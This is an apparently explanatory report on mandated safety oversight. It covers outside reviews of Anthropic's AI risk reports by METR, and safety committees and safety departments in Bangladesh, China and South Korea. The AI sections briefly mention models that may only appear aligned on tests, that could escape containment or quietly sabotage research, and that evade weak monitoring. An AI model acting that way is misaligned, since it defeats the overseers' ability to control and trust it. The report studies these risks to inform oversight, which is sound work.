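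Access to information creates a similar trade-off. Policies and organisation charts are safe to share but reveal little. Auditors would learn more from interviews, incident records, logs and code, but access to each increases the damage that a leak could do. Developers could let auditors read the most sensitive material only in a secure room or for a limited time, but if these limits are too strict, auditors would learn little more than they could from the organisation chart.

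The benefits also depend on people who can recognise bad practice. Training more auditors in AI would not entirely solve this, because the methods are unsettled. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured safety claims that others can cleanly verify or refute. It is also hard to tell whether a model is well behaved or has merely learned to do well on alignment tests. An auditor can confirm that a team ran its tests properly without being able to say what the results mean.

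### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in letting outsiders check its safety assessments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that there was a very low risk of the company's models acting against human wishes and contributing to a catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews of the report, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot it ran at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to their best internal models and non-public information.

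METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from the companies, although they let it use their models for free. It considers itself a research organisation rather than an auditor and cannot order a company to do anything. Its reviews are nevertheless the best available test of whether a developer's internal safety staff produce reliable assessments.

In an early review in May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk that automated AI research could dangerously speed up AI development (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and METR published an updated review that took those changes into account.

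Anthropic released its next risk report on 14 August. It covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and raised the company's misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to a Japanese trade press report, ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the danger from models like itself.

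Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

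This matters for safety roles because limited capability is the one protection a safety team does not provide, and it disappears as models improve. If METR is right, Anthropic's reassuring conclusion would become less reliable with each new model unless the company's monitoring and tests improved too. The review was fairly light, since the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

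For the next, more in-depth assessment, METR's researchers studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a figure of 1.9 times for the company's benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

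*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report, which described a smaller effect, with the private version. Anthropic told the public that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the company's overall acceleration exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

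Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to a threshold for dramatic acceleration, so even the trivial difference between 1.97 and 2 can matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

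Anthropic's staff had recorded the uncertainty in the private report, but the shorter public statement was less complete. An independent risk officer or auditor inside the company could have compared the two versions before publication and asked whether the public one was misleading. Under laws that rely on published documents, outsiders would see only the public version.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, though they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

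That argument is partly reasonable, because publishing a method for accelerating AI research could increase the risk that METR was investigating. But accepting it also lets the company decide which evidence about itself the public can see. None of the 12 companies' frameworks in the SaferAI study promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A regulator with its own right to read the unredacted evidence could protect the secrets without relying on the developer's judgement.

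thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

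### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Most of the safety roles described so far focus on the decision to release a model, but developers use their strongest models internally for months before release. METR identified three recent unreleased models at Anthropic, which finished training between July and October 2026. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable of them estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. People tend to misjudge their own productivity, but even a much smaller gain would give a company a strong reason to keep using such a model.

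On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

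OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The report suggests that concern extends well beyond the few people who resign in public, but it does not establish how many employees share these doubts or whether safety staff had formally objected to a particular model.

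A veto over releases would not help if a model escaped from a test or quietly sabotaged research while employees were using it. The person with the veto might even make matters worse by approving internal use as the cautious alternative to release. Anthropic's August report has a section on reviewing models before internal deployment, which is an earlier and more useful point for a check. Such a review needs someone with authority to take a model away from the company's own researchers, who may by then depend on it for most of their work.

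## Safety committees in Bangladeshi garment factories

Bangladesh offers some of the best evidence on what happens when someone seriously enforces a mandated safety function. In 2013 its parliament required garment factories to have safety committees, but most factories under government supervision ignored the rule. A group of foreign clothing buyers then enforced it at randomly chosen suppliers. The committees became much more active and the factories slightly safer, but mainly where management was already good.

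### A law that most factories ignored

The Rana Plaza factory building collapsed on the outskirts of Dhaka in April 2013, killing 1,134 workers and injuring thousands. Smaller accidents were already common. Labour organisations had counted at least 128 deaths and 1,866 injuries in the clothing industry the previous year. In July, under intense foreign pressure, Bangladesh amended its labour law to require a safety committee in every factory with 50 or more workers.

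The mandate is much more specific than the AI laws in Europe and the United States. A committee has 6 to 12 members, half of them workers. It must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter. It also investigates accidents and runs emergency drills. The employer must give members training and enough working time for their duties. But management appoints the president, and the committee can only recommend improvements.

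Factory owners resisted the committees because they saw them as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules, until September 2015, and the rules had little immediate effect. Before they were published, inspectors had found no committee at 242 of 555 factories (The Financial Express, *44pc rmg units have no safety committee*). In early 2016, inspectors surveyed 841 factories and found no committee at more than half (RMG Bangladesh, *Over half of BD RMG units yet to form safety committees*). The two surveys covered different factories, so they do not prove that compliance fell.

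By mid-2017, only 210 of the 1,549 factories under government supervision (about 14%) had formed a safety committee, according to J-PAL's summary *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh*. Inspectors were concentrating on unsafe buildings at the time, but RMG Bangladesh reported that repairs had still not begun a year and a half after the first inspections ended.

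Factories outside the government's programme seem to have done better. *Official data shows half of garment factories do not form safety committees* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2017) reports 2,174 committees in an industry of about 4,795 factories. If the two counts are comparable, roughly 60% of the remaining factories had a committee. Foreign buyers supervised most of these, so their pressure may have helped. But factories that sell to large foreign brands may already have been better run, and only an experiment could distinguish the two explanations.

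### What the buyers enforced

After Rana Plaza, European brands signed a safety agreement with trade unions. Several American retailers refused to join it and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Its 29 members, including Walmart, Target, Costco and Gap, accounted for most North American garment imports from Bangladesh. Their 600 to 700 supplier factories employed about 1.2 million people.

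The Alliance could suspend a factory that failed any of its safety programmes, and a suspended factory lost all 29 buyers at once. It suspended 179 factories in five and a half years, so managers had good reason to take the threat seriously. Columbia Business School's *Improving Workplace Safety* (2020) describes suspension as a potentially major blow to a factory's business. California's fines are a far weaker threat to a large AI developer.

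Alliance staff began the committee programme by checking whether workers had freely elected the body that chooses their committee representatives and whether the committee's membership followed the law. Workers often had not freely elected that body, and the factory held a new election if necessary.

After addressing the committee's membership, the Alliance began enforcing its work. The Alliance trained two workers and two managers from each committee for two days, and the committee scheduled the activities the law required. For the next six months, the factory had to send evidence of each activity within two or three days of completing it. Alliance staff followed up by phone, email and visits, some unannounced. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence moved closer to suspension.

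### How the experiment worked

The Alliance introduced its programmes in stages, so some factories had to wait anyway. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, randomly assigned 41 factories to start the training and monitoring immediately and 43 to start after the study. The 84 factories employed nearly 92,000 people. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups probably came from the programme.

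All 84 factories had already passed the first two checks, and nearly all had a committee on paper. The experiment therefore tested the effect of making committees work, not of creating them. Of the five stages, every factory had completed the one in which the post is filled, and the buyers were pushing for the later ones.

At the first visits, one in ten committees had never met, and only 15% had ever assessed the factory's risks. In a tenth of the factories, at least one worker representative said that managers had offered bribes or tried to block the committee's work. One factory's committee consisted entirely of managers. At the next visit it gave the names of worker members, but they were taking part on management's instructions.

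The research team spent three full days at each factory. The first visit came before the programme and the second about five months later, after three to four months of enforcement. The third came nine to ten months after the first, when the intensive monitoring was over. At each visit, the team interviewed managers, committee members and 20 randomly chosen workers, and photographed records. On the second and third visits, an assessor also checked the production floor against a safety checklist. Eighty factories remained after four dropped out, three of them because the Alliance had suspended them over building repairs.

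Managers who fear suspension have a reason to mislead researchers. In a 2023 draft of the paper, Boudreau checked managers' answers about building repairs and calls to a worker helpline against the Alliance's records. Managers in the enforced group were no more likely than other managers to mislead the researchers. The Alliance partly funded the study, but its members did not design it or choose what to measure, and no funder could block publication.

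### What changed in the factories

Boudreau combined the law's many requirements into a compliance index. Each component is measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely factories differ, and the index is their weighted average. Enforcement raised compliance by 0.22 standard deviations. On a single measure with a bell-shaped spread, a gain of that size would move a middle-ranked factory past about 9 of every 100 others. The safety index rose by 0.16, and a gain of that size would move the factory past about 6.

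| Outcome | After about five months | After nine to ten months |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | Up 0.22 standard deviations | Up 0.22 standard deviations |
| Physical safety and safety awareness | Up 0.16 standard deviations | Up 0.08, could be chance |
| Share of workers visiting the factory clinic each day | Down 15–16%, borderline evidence | Down, could be chance |
| Officially recorded injuries | Up 25%, could be chance | Up, could be chance |
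| Job satisfaction and mental well-being | Down 0.14 standard deviations | Up 0.07, could be chance |
| Wages, employment and productivity | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The committees' activities changed more visibly than the index did. By the second visit, 56% of the enforced committees had assessed their factory's risks, compared with 15% of the others. The enforced committees met about twice every three months, compared with 1.3 times for the others. Their minutes also appeared longer and referred more often to decisions and risk assessments, while the other committees wrote about fire safety in general terms.

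On the production floor, workers in the enforced group were 9–18% more likely to be using machines with proper guards and wearing the protective equipment their task required. This probably matters, because more than two thirds of the recorded injuries with a known body part were to the hands. The differences on most individual checklist items were too small to be conclusive, but nearly all were in the same direction.

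The committees made progress on gloves and machine guards, but they did not speed up building repairs, which address the hazard that destroyed Rana Plaza. Many of the outstanding repairs were expensive, and a committee that can only make recommendations may need longer than a few months to persuade a factory to pay for them. A quarter of the factories had also finished at least 90% of their repairs before the study began, so they had little room to improve.

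The gains seem to come more from better information than from any shift in power. Workers in the enforced group appeared more likely to report safety concerns, though the estimates are imprecise. They did not report that their committee had more authority over safety policy or responded better to their concerns. Worker representatives also did not report speaking more in meetings, so managers may have done much of the extra talking.

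Boudreau found no sign of the higher costs that owners had feared. The results make a fall in productivity of more than about 3.4% unlikely. Export prices did not rise, and factories did not cut wages, jobs or other benefits to pay for the committees. The lack of a clear gain for owners may also explain why so few had set up committees voluntarily.

Some factories only appeared to comply, even under close monitoring. Of the 36 factories that had joined the programme before the second visit, 13 had a committee that had never assessed the factory's risks, yet the Alliance's records showed an assessment at all 13. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The Alliance had real enforcement power and received regular paperwork, but it missed this failure, which a research team found in a one-day visit.

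### Why recorded injuries can rise when a committee works

A working committee should lower the official injury count by preventing injuries. But it should also raise the count by making workers more willing to report injuries, and a more active committee will probably record more accidents because the law gives committees the job of investigating them.

Suppose a factory has 40 injuries a year and records half of them, so its register shows 20. An active committee reduces the true number to 34 and persuades workers to report more of their injuries, so the register shows 25. Recorded injuries have risen by 25% while real injuries have fallen by 15%. An inspector who saw only the register would conclude that the committee had made the factory more dangerous.

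Boudreau anticipated this problem and used three measures that depend on reporting to different degrees. The safety index depends least on reporting because it relies heavily on what an assessor can see. Clinic logs depend on workers seeking treatment, but factories do not use them to report injuries to the government. The official injury register depends most on what workers and managers choose to disclose.

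The results fit the explanation. The safety index improved and clinic visits fell, while the number of recorded injuries rose. The increase came from minor injuries, which are easier to leave out of a register, and the estimate for major injuries was slightly negative. Workers in the enforced group were also 75% more likely to report an accident to the researchers.

However, none of the changes in recorded injuries was large enough to rule out chance, and only 66 factories had usable registers. The clinic logs covered 62 factories and were sometimes incomplete. Workers could also have avoided the clinic because they feared punishment for not wearing protective equipment, but they were as likely as before to say they would report an injury there.

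Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness. A developer with a capable safety team may find and report more dangerous behaviour than a competitor that rarely looks for it. California's annual incident summaries, due from 2027, could therefore make careful companies look worse, especially if readers treat a low number as evidence of safety. Independent tests of the models, like the assessor's checklist, would depend less on what companies choose to report.

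### Well-managed and badly managed factories

The average results hide a large difference between factories. Before the experiment, the researchers asked managers how often they met with workers about production. Boudreau used the answers as a rough measure of management quality and divided the factories at the midpoint.

In the better-managed half of the factories, enforcement raised compliance by 0.36 standard deviations and the safety index by 0.23. In the other half, the gains were 0.08 and 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap in compliance between the halves is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap in safety is less certain because each half contained only about 40 factories, split between the enforced and comparison groups.

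Enforcement also seems to have done some harm in the badly managed factories. Workers' job satisfaction and well-being fell there by 0.27 standard deviations in the first months but had recovered by the third visit. They hardly changed in the better-managed factories. Boudreau suggests that a committee depends on trust between workers and managers, and that workers who saw it fail may have learned that their employer was unwilling or unable to listen. J-PAL suggests the programme raised expectations that the factory could not meet. The data cannot show which explanation is correct.

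Meeting frequency measures only one habit, but other surveys of clothing manufacturers show that companies that meet often tend to be well managed in general. Boudreau could not randomly assign good management, however, and well-managed factories differ in other ways too. The split between better- and worse-managed factories therefore suggests, but does not prove, that outside pressure works best on companies already able to respond.

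The Alliance responded to the finding with a training programme to help middle managers handle safety. Nobody has tested whether such training would make enforcement work in the weaker factories. The two days of training for committee members did not seem to explain the gains in the original experiment, so a short course may not be enough.

### What lasted after the monitoring

Three to four months after the intensive monitoring ended, the enforced factories were still 0.22 standard deviations ahead on compliance. This is encouraging, because factories that complied only for the monitors could have stopped holding meetings at that point. But the Alliance still audited 15% of the enforced factories in the six months after the programme and could still suspend any of them.

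The safety advantage shrank from 0.16 to 0.08 standard deviations, and the smaller estimate could be due to chance. The two estimates are also statistically compatible with each other, so it is unclear whether the advantage really faded. The comparison factories may have been improving too, which would partly explain the smaller estimate and mean that the experiment understates what enforcement achieved. Their managers generally knew they would have to join the programme later, and 69% of the factories in the study belonged to companies with more than one plant, where good practices could spread.

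The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as planned. Twenty-two of its 29 members joined a successor, Nirapon, which was still running a similar committee programme in mid-2023. The buyers evidently thought supervision was still necessary. No one has followed the original factories long enough to know whether their committees would keep working without supervision.

### Limits of the experiment

The experiment was too small and too short to measure an effect on deaths, and no worker died in an accident at any of the factories while it ran. It also provides no evidence about disasters. Boudreau thinks that better safety habits and information could reduce the risk of death, but leaves the question to later research. Safety committees may be better at dealing with hazards that workers see every day than with rare structural failures, which the greatest risks from AI more closely resemble.

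The experiment also did not test whether having a committee is better than having none, because nearly every factory had one from the start. It did not isolate the effect of the law either, since both groups were subject to the same law and supplied the same buyers. One group differed in receiving six months of close attention. Studies of committees in Europe and North America cover more ordinary conditions, but they are not randomised.

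After Rana Plaza, buyers were under unusual public pressure to enforce the rules in Bangladesh, which may have made the programme more effective than it would be elsewhere. The same pressure may also have led the comparison factories to improve on their own, which would make the measured effect smaller. Boudreau considers it unclear which influence was stronger.

Finally, the threat came from customers, who can drop a supplier without persuading a court. They cannot use this threat against factories that do not sell to them. According to Columbia Business School, Boudreau sees enforcement by buyers as a short-to-medium-term solution and considers it essential that the government become able to enforce the law across the whole industry.

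## Required safety departments in Chinese and South Korean firms

China and South Korea rely on the state to make firms take safety seriously, whereas in Bangladesh safety committees became more active once foreign buyers threatened to drop factories that neglected them. Chinese law specifies which safety staff a firm must employ, and local officials do most of the checking. In South Korea, top managers can go to prison if their neglect of safety leads to a worker's death. Large Korean companies responded by expanding their safety departments, but it is much less clear how many lives this has saved.

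### Which safety staff Chinese firms must employ

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Work Safety* (2021) requires mines, metal smelters, builders, transport companies and firms that handle dangerous goods to have a safety department or full-time safety staff, however small they are. Other firms have the same duty if they employ more than 100 people. Firms with 100 or fewer employees need only a part-time safety officer. The law firm CMS lists the 100-employee threshold among amendments that took effect in December 2014.

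Mines, smelters and most firms that handle dangerous goods must also employ certified safety engineers. In all the high-risk industries, the top manager and the safety staff must pass a government exam. However, the article on staffing sets no ratio of safety staff to workers, so a smelter with 3,000 workers could in principle comply by employing only a few.

The staff's legal duties include drafting safety rules and emergency plans, training workers, looking for hazards, running drills and checking that managers fix the problems the staff find. They must also stop supervisors from giving orders that break the safety rules. Bangladesh's committees, by contrast, can only recommend improvements. A Chinese firm must consult its safety staff before making business decisions that affect safety, but it does not have to follow their advice.

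To protect these employees, the law also bars firms from cutting their pay or dismissing them for doing their job. It requires mines, smelters and firms that make or store dangerous goods to notify the regulator when they appoint or remove a safety manager.

### Fines for firms, managers and safety staff

A firm without the required department or engineers gets a deadline to comply and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), the same maximum as in China's rules on recommendation algorithms. The fine may well cost less than employing an engineer for a year. If the firm misses the deadline, it faces a second fine of up to 200,000 yuan and an order to suspend production, which threatens a working factory much more than the fines do.

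The top manager is personally responsible for safety. A manager whose neglect leads to an accident is fined 40% to 100% of the previous year's income, depending on how serious the accident was. CMS reported that fines for individuals ranged from 30% to 80% under the 2014 version of the law. Safety staff can also lose 20% to 50% of a year's income, along with their qualification, if their own neglect causes an accident. These penalties give staff a reason to do the job properly, but also to keep records proving that they warned someone.

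In 2021 the legislature extended responsibility for safety to the whole workforce. *Compliance with China's Amended Work Safety Law*, a summary by the law firm Zhong Lun, explains that the earlier system concentrated on the person in charge. Firms must now write down every employee's safety duties and assess how well each person performs them. Spreading responsibility this widely could dilute it, a danger Schuett raised about AI companies, although the law still holds the top manager primarily responsible. The amendment also raised the maximum fine on a company after a very serious accident from 20 million yuan to 100 million.

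### Why local officials hold back

Whether firms follow these rules depends largely on inspectors who work for local governments. In *The Impact of Transparency and Accountability Mechanisms on Bureaucratic Inertia*, Biddulph (2019) attributes such inspectors' frequent failure to act partly to laziness, which the central government usually blames, and partly to a system that gives even hard-working inspectors good reasons to do little.

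Local leaders have growth targets to meet, so they press inspectors not to enforce the law strictly. An inspector who stops work at a mine reduces output and jobs in the district. If the owner challenges a penalty and wins, the inspector may be personally liable. Inspectors can also get into trouble for inaction, but mainly when they find a hazard and fail to deal with it. An inspector who never visits a plant may therefore take less personal risk than one who visits, records a problem and cannot get it fixed.

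Procedural requirements add to the reluctance. When Biddulph wrote, on-the-spot fines for companies were capped at 1,000 yuan (about $150), but each still required two officials, a written decision and a copy for the files. Larger fines required a full investigation and a legal review. Inspectors could order a firm to suspend work, but only another agency could close it permanently. If a firm refused to pay a fine, inspectors had to go to court.

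Suppose an inspector finds that a furniture factory with 150 workers has no safety officer. The inspector could start the formal procedure, but the county wants to keep the employer. The inspector could instead informally tell the owner to appoint someone. The owner then gives the title to an office manager whose work does not change. The inspector can close the file, and the factory is recorded as compliant.

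When accidents become politically embarrassing, the central government orders a campaign in which officials must meet enforcement targets. In a campaign against dust and toxic substances that ended in 2010, inspectors visited 152,013 firms, found 442,339 hazards (nearly three per firm) and closed 341 firms (about one in 450). The number of hazards suggests that many firms were not checking their own workplaces well, though the campaign concentrated on mining and other dusty industries. Biddulph argues that campaigns leave the underlying conflict between safety and economic growth unresolved and weaken local agencies, whose priorities change with the political mood.

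Workers can do little to make up for weak inspection because they have few means of making officials act on the violations they report. Trade unions can suggest that an employer evacuate a dangerous site, but cannot order workers to leave.

Biddulph studied inspectors, not company safety departments, and did not count how many firms lacked the required staff. Some large companies may run good departments whether or not anyone inspects them. Mines of any size must employ full-time safety staff, but the small private and village-owned ones had the worst safety record in the industry. When the government closed many of them, illegal mines spread, and inspectors had even less control over those.

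The 2021 amendments address one of these problems by allowing prosecutors to sue agencies that neglect supervision. Zhong Lun says the change responded to local governments that tolerated or ignored accidents. It makes inaction riskier for officials, but they still have growth targets to meet. Biddulph also argues that extra liability can make officials more cautious instead of more active.

### Why official Chinese totals need care

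The Chinese government counted 60,000 workplace accidents and 41,000 deaths in 2016. Safety agencies say their rules have reduced deaths, but Biddulph cites two engineering researchers, Geng and Saleh, who argue that such claims do not reflect reality.

Many of the people who report accidents have an interest in a low number. Officials have safety targets to meet, and the owner of an illegal mine has strong reasons to hide a death. Penalties also rise at fixed thresholds. If an accident kills two people, it is classed as ordinary, and a negligent top manager is fined 40% of a year's income. A third death moves the accident up a class and raises the fine to 60%, so the manager has a financial reason to leave that death out of the report.

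Even an accurate total of deaths would be weak evidence of whether safety departments work. Deaths can fall because people move from mining to office work, or because a recession shuts building sites. To measure the effect of the staffing rule, researchers would need to compare similar firms just above and below the 100-employee threshold, using records that the firms and local officials had not influenced.

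### South Korea's threat to executives

South Korea's legislature passed the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) to hold top managers responsible for deaths at work. It took effect in January 2022 for businesses with 50 or more employees and two years later for those with 5 to 49. Businesses with fewer than five employees are exempt from the rules on workplace accidents.

Under the Act, the manager responsible for the business must set up a safety management system with enough people and money to prevent accidents. If the manager fails to do so and a worker dies as a result, the penalty is at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $670,000), or both. The company can be fined up to 5 billion won. Penalties are lower for accidents that seriously injure at least two people or make at least three ill.

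The Act's Enforcement Decree (2021) requires a business to create a safety department if it has at least 500 regular workers or is one of the 200 highest-ranked construction companies, and if other safety law already requires it to have three or more safety and health specialists. The department must be dedicated to overseeing safety across the whole business, so a company cannot just add the task to its human resources office.

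The decree also regulates matters that the AI laws mostly leave open. Managers must set a safety budget and spend it as planned. They must give those in charge of safety at each site the authority and money they need, and evaluate their work at least twice a year. If safety specialists also have other jobs, the company must guarantee them a minimum amount of time for safety work. The company must keep written records of all this for five years. Of the five stages, the decree covers filling the post, resources and authority.

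The Act does not penalise the lack of a safety department by itself. Prosecutors can act on a missing department only after a serious accident, and they must prove that the manager's failure led to the accident, which is difficult with organisational failings. In one case, an appeal court agreed that a company had no standards for evaluating its safety managers but acquitted the chief executive on that point because prosecutors had not proved that the lack of standards contributed to the deaths.

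### What Korean companies did

Large companies expanded their safety departments before the Act took effect. Asia Economy's *Companies Busy 'Expanding Safety Organizations' Ahead of Serious Accident Punishment Act Enforcement* reported that Hyundai Heavy Industries had increased its safety headquarters staff by 20%, and Dongkuk Steel had increased its safety and environmental specialists from about 60 to 86. Hyundai Construction had already set up a safety headquarters with about 300 employees. The steelmaker POSCO created a unit to manage safety at its subcontractors.

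Smaller companies had more trouble. The day before the Act took effect, Kim, Oh and Kim quoted one complaint in *Serious Accident Punishment Act D-1... Anxious Small Businesses* that safety experts were hard to find. When a mandate applies to many firms at once, there may not be enough qualified people for all of them, and larger firms get around the shortage by paying more.

Companies also spent heavily on protecting themselves from liability. About a month after the Act took effect, Asia Economy's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* described firms preparing paperwork to shield their chief executives, and quoted a complaint that everyone was looking for ways to avoid responsibility. The five-year record rule makes this more tempting, because a complete set of files is also a defence in court. 이데일리's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026) reported that many firms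 had spent more on legal defence and compensation than on prevention, but that this was changing as the cost of accidents rose, with safety budgets now growing faster than research budgets.

The best evidence from inside companies is *중대재해처벌법 효과성 연구* (2025), a study by the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions' research institute. It combined case studies of five workplaces with a survey of 365 people who work on safety, 160 on the union side and 205 on the management side. In the five workplaces, managers took safety more seriously and gave safety departments more staff, money and authority.

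In the survey, 44% of the union side and 44% of the management side said the Act had helped improve safety management, while 13% and 17% respectively disagreed. Both sides saw much less progress on work intensity and workers' influence over safety. The institute opposes weak enforcement and the answers are opinions, but the result is more credible because two groups that usually disagree gave similar answers. The responses suggest the Act strengthened the departments without changing the pace of work, which the institute considers an underlying cause of accidents.

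### The safety executive as a legal shield

The Act defines the responsible manager as the person with overall authority over the business "or" a person with corresponding responsibility for safety. Many companies appointed a chief safety officer alongside the chief executive. If the "or" means only one of them can be guilty, the appointment shifts the risk of prison from the chief executive to the safety officer.

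A district court accepted this reading on 19 December 2025, in a case about a worker crushed on a lifting platform. It acquitted the chief executive because the company had given its chief safety officer the final say over safety budgets, staff and organisation. The court added that a chief executive would still be liable if they had personally made the final decision on the safety matter in question. In the column *중대재해처벌법상의 경영책임자는 CEO인가, CSO인가?*, 홍, a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, acknowledges the suspicion that companies appoint safety chiefs to protect the boss, but argues that a specialist with real authority may protect workers better than a chief executive who has to decide everything.

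On 20 October 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a four-year prison sentence for Park Soon-kwan, head of the battery maker Aricell, over a factory fire that killed 23 people in June 2024. The ruling made it harder for company heads to avoid liability. *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정* (최, 2026) reports that this was the first time the court had set out who counts as a responsible manager.

Whatever their title, a safety executive can take the chief executive's place in the court's view only if they have comparable authority over safety across the whole business. This includes the final decision on staff and money within an allotted budget. Judges consider how often the chief executive gave orders or had to approve decisions. If the safety executive cannot decide alone, the chief executive remains liable. Nobody at Aricell met this standard.

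The rule gives chief executives a reason to give safety officers real power, because a powerless officer no longer protects them from responsibility. At Corvane, the hypothetical AI developer, the risk officer could object to a release but not stop it, so under the Korean test the chief executive would remain responsible for releases.

The Supreme Court also found that Aricell's rules and plan for assessing risks did not count as the required procedure, because they did not specifically address the danger of lithium batteries exploding. The company had stopped doing assessments in 2023, after three battery explosions in 2021 and 2022.

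In other cases, safety staff have fared worse than executives. Three workers died when part of a quarry owned by Sampyo collapsed two days after the Act took effect. 허's *중처법 1호 사건 삼표 회장 무죄…‘경영책임자’ 해석이 쟁점* describes the first verdict in the case, in February 2026. Prosecutors had charged the group's chairman under the Act, but the court acquitted him, holding that the responsible manager is normally the chief executive. It also acquitted the former chief executive, whom prosecutors had charged only under a different safety law. Four people who worked at the quarry, including the site manager and a safety officer, received suspended sentences.

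In November 2026 a court acquitted the head of an air cargo company but gave suspended sentences to its safety manager and a crew leader (서울신문, *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄*, 2026). A safety manager can therefore be more likely to be convicted than the person who sets the budget.

Convicted executives often stay out of prison. *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란* (김, 2026) reports a suspended two-year sentence for the former head of SeAH Besteel, a steelmaker where five workers had died at one plant since the Act took effect. Cases also take a long time. In a parliamentary research service's survey of 1,252 cases, cited by Asia Economy, 73% were still unresolved. The acquittal rate was 10.7%, compared with 3.1% for criminal cases in general.

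Prosecutions are nevertheless becoming more common. Herald Business' *National Assembly Library publishes data report on serious industrial accidents* (2026) reports that 12 people were indicted in 2022 and 185 in 2025. In January 2026, the Supreme Court (대법원, 2026) also closed off one way of avoiding the Act. It rejected a company's argument that the Act did not yet apply because the plant where the accident happened had fewer than 50 workers.

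### Deaths since 2022

Workplace deaths in South Korea have fallen since the Act took effect, but mostly in 2026. OhmyNews' *9월까지 산재사망 457명... 통계작성 3년 만에 첫 증가 전환* (2025) gives 510 deaths for the first nine months of 2022 and 459 for the same period in 2023. The table shows the later figures, with construction sites grouped by project value, split at 5 billion won, instead of by number of workers.

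| January to September | All deaths | 50 or more workers | Fewer than 50 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 443 | 194 | 249 |
| 2025 | 457 | 182 | 275 |
| 2026 | 366 | 143 | 223 |

These figures leave out deaths in which the employer clearly broke no law, so they partly depend on investigators' judgement. Broader counts are higher.

Workplace deaths were already falling before the Act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) reports 1,476 fatal cases in 2000 and 828 in 2021, a fall of about 2.7% a year, even though the insured workforce doubled. In the Act's first three years, the nine-month figures fell by about 3.6% a year. The two series count deaths differently, but together they show little sign of a sudden change in 2022.

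In the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, Park, Woo and Lee compared how injury, disease and death rates changed between 2017 and 2023 in businesses covered by South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act and in smaller ones not yet covered. If deaths fall equally in both groups, the cause is probably something they share, such as better equipment or a weak economy. They found no statistically significant reduction in injuries or deaths nationwide. Disease rates did fall in construction, but work-related diseases often take years to develop, so better prevention is unlikely to have reduced them so quickly.

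This is the strongest available evidence, but it covers only the Act's first two years, when there were few convictions. The smaller businesses also knew that the Act would apply to them in 2024, so the comparison would understate its effect if they started to improve early. After the Act took effect for them, their average yearly deaths fell from 371 to 345, or 7%, according to Herald Business. Deaths rose between 2024 and 2025 at businesses with fewer than five workers, which remain exempt.

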